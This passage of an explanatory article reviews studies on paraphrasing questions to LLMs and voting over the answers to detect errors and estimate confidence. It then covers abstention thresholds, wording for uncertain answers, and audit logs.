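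Cox and colleagues call the part due to wording epistemic uncertainty and the rest aleatoric uncertainty. These terms are a little misleading here because they usually distinguish ignorance from chance, and a model that gives 0.63 under every wording may also not know the answer. To apply the same split to free-text answers, the researchers represent each answer as a list of numbers and add up the variances of the numbers. Two answers with similar meanings then contribute less variance than two unrelated ones.

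### Whether spreading the samples helps to find errors

Cox and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the first 1,000 validation questions from each of two factual benchmarks, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google). For each question, they drew 6 or 12 answers at temperature one, either all from one randomly chosen paraphrase or spread evenly over several. GPT-3.5 also graded the answers, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

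The scores below measure how well the total variance separates wrong answers from right ones. They use the same scale as Tan and colleagues' detection scores, but in percent, so a score of 50 is no better than chance.

| Paraphrases × samples of each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 79.0 | 66.8 |
| 2 × 3 | 82.9 | 68.2 |
| 3 × 2 | 84.3 | 68.9 |
| 6 × 1 | 84.9 | 69.6 |
| 1 × 12 | 83.5 | 69.2 |
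| 2 × 6 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 3 × 4 | 86.4 | 70.8 |
| 4 × 3 | 87.4 | 71.1 |
| 6 × 2 | 86.4 | 72.0 |

Six answers to six paraphrases identified errors slightly better than twelve answers to one paraphrase. This is good evidence for the first reply, because the baseline used the same kind of paraphrases and differed only in how it spread the samples. The gain on TriviaQA also held for four measures of disagreement other than variance, whose scores rose by 3.9 to 5.5 points when the researchers spread six samples over six paraphrases. On Natural Questions, the scores for three of those four rose by 1.8 to 3.2 points, but the score for plain entropy, which treats "USA" and "United States" as different answers, fell by 0.3.

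Cox and colleagues report that paraphrasing improved the score without reducing accuracy. Raising the sampling temperature also improved the score but reduced accuracy. Paraphrasing helped more than adding irrelevant tokens or changing the system's instructions.

Splitting the variance did little to improve error detection. With three paraphrases and four samples of each, the score on TriviaQA was 86.3 using only the variance within wordings, 85.8 using only the variance between them, and 86.4 using both. The split is more useful for diagnosing why answers vary than for deciding which to trust.

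The researchers call these scores calibration, but they measure only whether right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. A system that stated 90 percent confidence in every right answer and 80 percent in every wrong one would get a perfect score despite being badly overconfident about its errors.

They also compared two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, again scoring error detection by total variance. One was the base model, trained only to predict text, and the other was trained further to act as a chat assistant.

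| Paraphrases × samples of each | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 87.5 | 79.2 | 77.8 | 68.1 |
| 2 × 6 | 87.8 | 81.8 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| 3 × 4 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 71.6 |
| 4 × 3 | 88.1 | 82.5 | 77.9 | 72.9 |
| 6 × 2 | 88.1 | 83.6 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

Paraphrasing raised the chat model's scores by four to five points and hardly changed the base model's. Cox and colleagues conclude that chat training may make a model more sensitive to wording. They support this with a second measure, the share of the variance that comes from wording:

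| Paraphrases × samples of each | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat | Expected without sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 34.0% | 38.0% | 25.5% | 32.1% | 16.7% |
| 3 × 4 | 38.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% | 25.0% |
| 4 × 3 | 44.2% | 46.3% | 40.3% | 43.9% | 33.3% |
| 6 × 2 | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 54.6% | 50.0% |

The last column is nonzero because small samples from identical distributions have different averages by chance. With *n* samples per wording, these chance differences account for roughly 1/*n* of the variance.

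The second measure is less convincing than the first. Its formula includes a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, so a question on which every answer is the same gets a share of exactly one half. Consider a model that always gives the same answer on half the questions and is completely insensitive to wording on the rest. If the figures are averages over questions, its share in the first row would be about 33 percent, almost the same as the base model's 34.0 on TriviaQA. Chat training tends to narrow the range of a model's answers, which could raise its share for the same reason.

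These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently, but the results agree with those of Kamoda and colleagues, who found better calibration after aggregation on all four models they compared. The first reply is therefore mostly right about the value of the average, but it gives no reason to withhold the disagreement from the user. If answers to several wordings reveal more about errors than repeated answers to one, the user loses more when the system discards that information.

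### Why vote share is not a probability

The obvious number to show is the vote share, the fraction of rephrasings that gave the most common answer. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, tested it as a measure of confidence on three small models and three multiple-choice science benchmarks. They had the model rephrase each question ten times without showing it the answer options, then took the most common answer. They tried four styles of rephrasing, from replacing words with synonyms to "expansion", which adds detail and context.

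The main baseline assumed 100 percent confidence in every answer, so it could not rank them. Its detection score was therefore 0.5 by construction, and any improvement over it means little. Repeated sampling of the original question is a fairer comparison. The table gives results on ARC-Challenge, with greedy answers to expanded questions.

| Model | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, vote | Detection, repeated sampling | Detection, rephrasings |
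|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74.2% | 60.2% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.3% | 37.3% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.8% | 44.1% | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Rephrasing detected errors better but lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rephrasings destroyed the question's meaning. This is plausible, since one expansion of a question about where food first undergoes chemical change adds the phrase "through enzyme secretion". Bad rephrasings may also have inflated the detection scores, because the errors they cause tend to come with disagreement among the answers. A builder who sees a similar loss could output the answer to the original wording and use the rephrasings only to decide how much to trust it.

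Yang and colleagues also offer a theory of why vote share might work. Suppose there are two possible answers, greedy decoding picks the one with the higher score, and each rephrasing adds random noise to the difference between the scores. If the noise follows a logistic distribution with mean zero and scale one, the expected vote share for an answer equals the probability the model would give that answer without the noise.

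Treating the vote share as the model's probability works only if the noise from rephrasing has the right scale. If the model's log odds for an answer are 1, its probability is 0.73, and noise with a scale of one gives an expected vote share of 0.73 too. With half as much noise the expected share is 0.88, and with twice as much it is 0.62. Rephrasings that stay close to the original wording therefore make the same model look more confident than rephrasings that depart further from it. Even with the right scale, the vote share would only recover the model's own probability, which may be badly calibrated.

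In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) compared vote share with other measures on newer models. They used 7,731 facts from Wikidata, five sentence templates for each type of fact and a fixed list of possible answers. Their Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and always stating 50 percent confidence scores 0.25.

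| Model | Probability from one template | Share of templates | Averaged confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.133 | 0.124 | 0.083 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.130 | 0.110 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| OPT 125M | 0.241 | 0.273 | 0.130 |

The program calculates the averaged confidence by adding the probabilities from the templates that gave the selected answer and dividing by five. If three templates give that answer with a probability of 0.8 each, the share is 0.60 and the averaged confidence is 0.48. Averaged confidence had a better Brier score than the share for all 25 models in the comparison.

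But the share in this experiment is not always that of the most common answer. Kissling and colleagues say they selected the answer the model gave with the lowest confidence. Taken literally, this means that if four templates give Afghanistan with a probability of 0.9 and the fifth gives Iran with 0.4, the system outputs Iran, with a share of one fifth. This rule may favour measures that produce low confidence, so averaged confidence may not have an advantage of the same size under an ordinary majority vote.

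They also describe a voting rule with minimum agreement, which rejects the result unless, for example, at least two answers match, but they did not use it in their experiments. They note that a rejected prediction has zero calibration error by design, so a system could achieve perfect calibration by rejecting everything. Anyone who uses such a rule should also report how many questions the system answers.

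There is a more basic reason why vote share isn't a probability of being right. It describes the model's answers to one question, while calibration depends on how often such answers turn out to be right across many questions. In the earlier example of 100 questions with correct shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, votes over five wordings give these results:

| Vote | Vote share | How often this happens | How often the winner is right |
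|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 35% | 68% |
| 3–2 | 60% | 29% | 53% |

The vote share is higher than the accuracy in every row. A unanimous vote is wrong about one time in eight, because the model gives the same wrong answer to most phrasings of some questions.

### Setting a threshold for not answering

A table like this one, made from real data, is all a builder needs to correct the vote shares and decide when the system should decline:

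1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble the ones users ask.
2. Run the complete procedure on each, and record the split of the votes and whether the winner was right.
3. Calculate the accuracy for each split.
4. Choose which splits are good enough to answer.
5. Check the choice on questions that played no part in steps 1 to 4.

Step 4 involves the same trade-off as deciding whether to ask a clarifying question. If a wrong answer causes a loss of *L* and declining to answer causes a loss of *c*, the system should answer when the winning answer's accuracy, *a*, is above 1 − c/L.

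If a wrong answer is five times as bad as declining, *a* has to exceed 0.8, so the system in the example should answer only after a 5–0 vote. It would then answer 36 percent of the questions, with 88 percent accuracy. If a wrong answer is three times as bad, a 4–1 vote is also barely enough, and the system would answer 71 percent of the questions, with 78 percent accuracy. If it answered every question, its accuracy would be 71 percent.

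This rule has to use the accuracy for the specific vote split. The 78 percent figure covers all votes of at least 4–1, including the much more reliable unanimous ones, so it would overstate the accuracy of a 4–1 vote.

A small sample can't settle some of these decisions. With 500 labelled questions, the example would give about 180 unanimous votes, with a margin of error of about 5 points, and 147 votes of 3–2, with a margin of about 8. The second margin is too wide to establish that a 3–2 winner is right more often than not. Showing with 95 percent confidence that unanimous answers are wrong less than 1 percent of the time takes even more data, about 300 unanimous answers with no errors.

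The table also stops being valid when the model, the rephraser or the mix of questions changes. An average over easy and obscure subjects can greatly overstate accuracy on the obscure ones, so separate tables are worthwhile where there is enough data. If the program stops early, a 3–0 result needs its own row.

Kissling and colleagues tested a threshold of this kind by rejecting answers from Gemma 7B with an averaged confidence below 0.1. This removed less than 30 percent of the questions and raised accuracy on the rest by about 15 percentage points. A cut-off this low may not suit other systems, because the same score can mean different things in different systems. This is another reason to choose the cut-off from labelled data.

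For multiple-choice questions, the margin between the two highest answer probabilities under a single template may be a good enough signal. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found that this margin differed from the actual accuracy by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.8 points for the averaged confidence over five templates. The averaged confidence had a much better Brier score, 0.076 compared with 0.126, so it separated right answers from wrong ones better. But the margin needs only one wording, so a builder could try it before adding more.

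### What people do when they see disagreement

The second reply depends on people making good use of the disagreement. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 252 people and a single question, which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages prepared by the researchers with ChatGPT. Each passage named either the United Kingdom (the correct answer) or Germany. Participants could not search for more information.

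Lee and colleagues found that people who read contradictory passages rated the AI as less capable. After adjusting for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct, they also found that contradiction improved readers' scores on questions about the text. The improvement appeared with two passages, but the effect was not significant with three. One participant said that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". Others counted, and trusted the answer "Germany" because two of the three passages gave it.

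The most relevant result is for participants whose answer differed from the one in most of the passages. The table shows the sums of the researchers' counts of how many of these participants changed their minds.

| Participant's first answer | Passages favour | One passage, or all agree | Two of three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The right answer | 36 of 38 switched | 27 of 38 switched |
| Right | The wrong answer | 18 of 19 switched | 11 of 16 switched |

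Seeing a dissenting passage made people less willing to follow the majority, by about 25 percentage points whether the majority was right or wrong. The groups were small, but there is no sign that participants could tell a correct majority from an incorrect one. Their added caution led some of them to miss a correct answer they had no way to check. So if most answers that win 3–2 are right, telling users only that the phrasings disagreed could do more harm than good when they can't look anything up.

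After their think-aloud study, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight difficult yes/no questions with the help of responses from a fictional system called Theta, half of which were wrong. Three of the twelve wrong responses with explanations happened to contradict themselves. One response stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants agreed with the self-contradictory wrong responses 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for wrong responses with consistent explanations.

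This is weaker evidence about rephrasings than it may seem. The contradictions occurred within a single response, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so something else about those three questions may have mattered. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would have led people to abandon right answers too.

Links to sources had a more useful effect. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2 to 68.2 percent and raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 73.4 percent. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Si, Goyal and colleagues similarly found in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* that 80 crowdworkers relied too much on a model when its explanation was wrong.

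The second reply is therefore only partly right. A system can easily show that its answers disagreed, and people respond when it does, but they also need a way to find out which answer is right. It makes sense to put a source next to the notice, and to avoid following a split vote with a fluent explanation of why the winning answer must be correct.

### What to say for each result

These messages are for a case where the user asked which city Brasília replaced as Brazil's capital and the labelled data support answering after a 3–2 vote. None of the studies above tested messages like these, so a builder should try them on users first.

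| Result | Message |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | "Rio de Janeiro." (with a link to a source) |
| 3 of 5, with two for Salvador | "Rio de Janeiro, but this answer is uncertain. Other wordings of your question gave Salvador. Please check this source before relying on it." |
| 2–2–1 | "There is no reliable answer to give you. Different wordings of your question gave Rio de Janeiro and Salvador equally often. This source may settle it." |

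The first message leaves out the vote because "Five out of five checks agree" would wrongly suggest five independent confirmations. If the product displays a confidence figure, it should be the measured accuracy of unanimous votes, which is 88 percent in the example.

For the same reason, the second message shouldn't call the answer 60 percent likely. Given the figures above, an accurate description would be "right about half the time in our tests". Naming Salvador gives the user something specific to check. If the vote was 3–1–1, no single alternative stands out, so the message only needs to say that the other wordings gave different answers.

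In the 2–2–1 case, a tie-breaking rule could still produce an answer, but the user wouldn't know that the answer depended on the rule. If the split reflects different readings of the question, the system should ask which one the user meant instead of sending this message. Lee and colleagues suggest showing the two most common answers with the percentage of outputs that gave each, which suits a tie well. They also found that people did worse on the main question when the incorrect passage came first, so the program should randomise the order of tied answers. Where a wrong guess could be dangerous, it is safer to give the source and name neither city.

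### What to log for auditors

Even a user who sees the notice can't reconstruct how the system arrived at its answer. An auditor can, if the system keeps these records:

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The original question and its single-call answer | How stable and accurate the model is without voting |
| Every rephrasing, including rejected ones and the reasons | Whether the wordings kept the same meaning |
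| Every raw response, including refusals | Whether errors came from the model or from reading its output |
| The group assigned to each answer | Whether the program matched answers correctly |
| Probabilities, where available | Whether a narrow or confident preference decided the result |
| Model version, settings, voting rule and threshold | Whether two runs are comparable |
| The message the user received | Whether it reflected the disagreement |

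If the original question is already one of the calls, the first record requires no extra call. The builder can also collect two or more answers per rephrasing for a small random sample of questions, so that an auditor can separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness. Questions may contain personal information, so the builder should restrict access to the logs and delete them after a fixed period.

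Outside testers usually have no access to logs. The provider can help by stating that the system combines several answers, and by offering a test mode that returns the individual responses or turns voting off. A tester could then reword a question and measure separately how stable the model's individual answers and the system's combined answers are.
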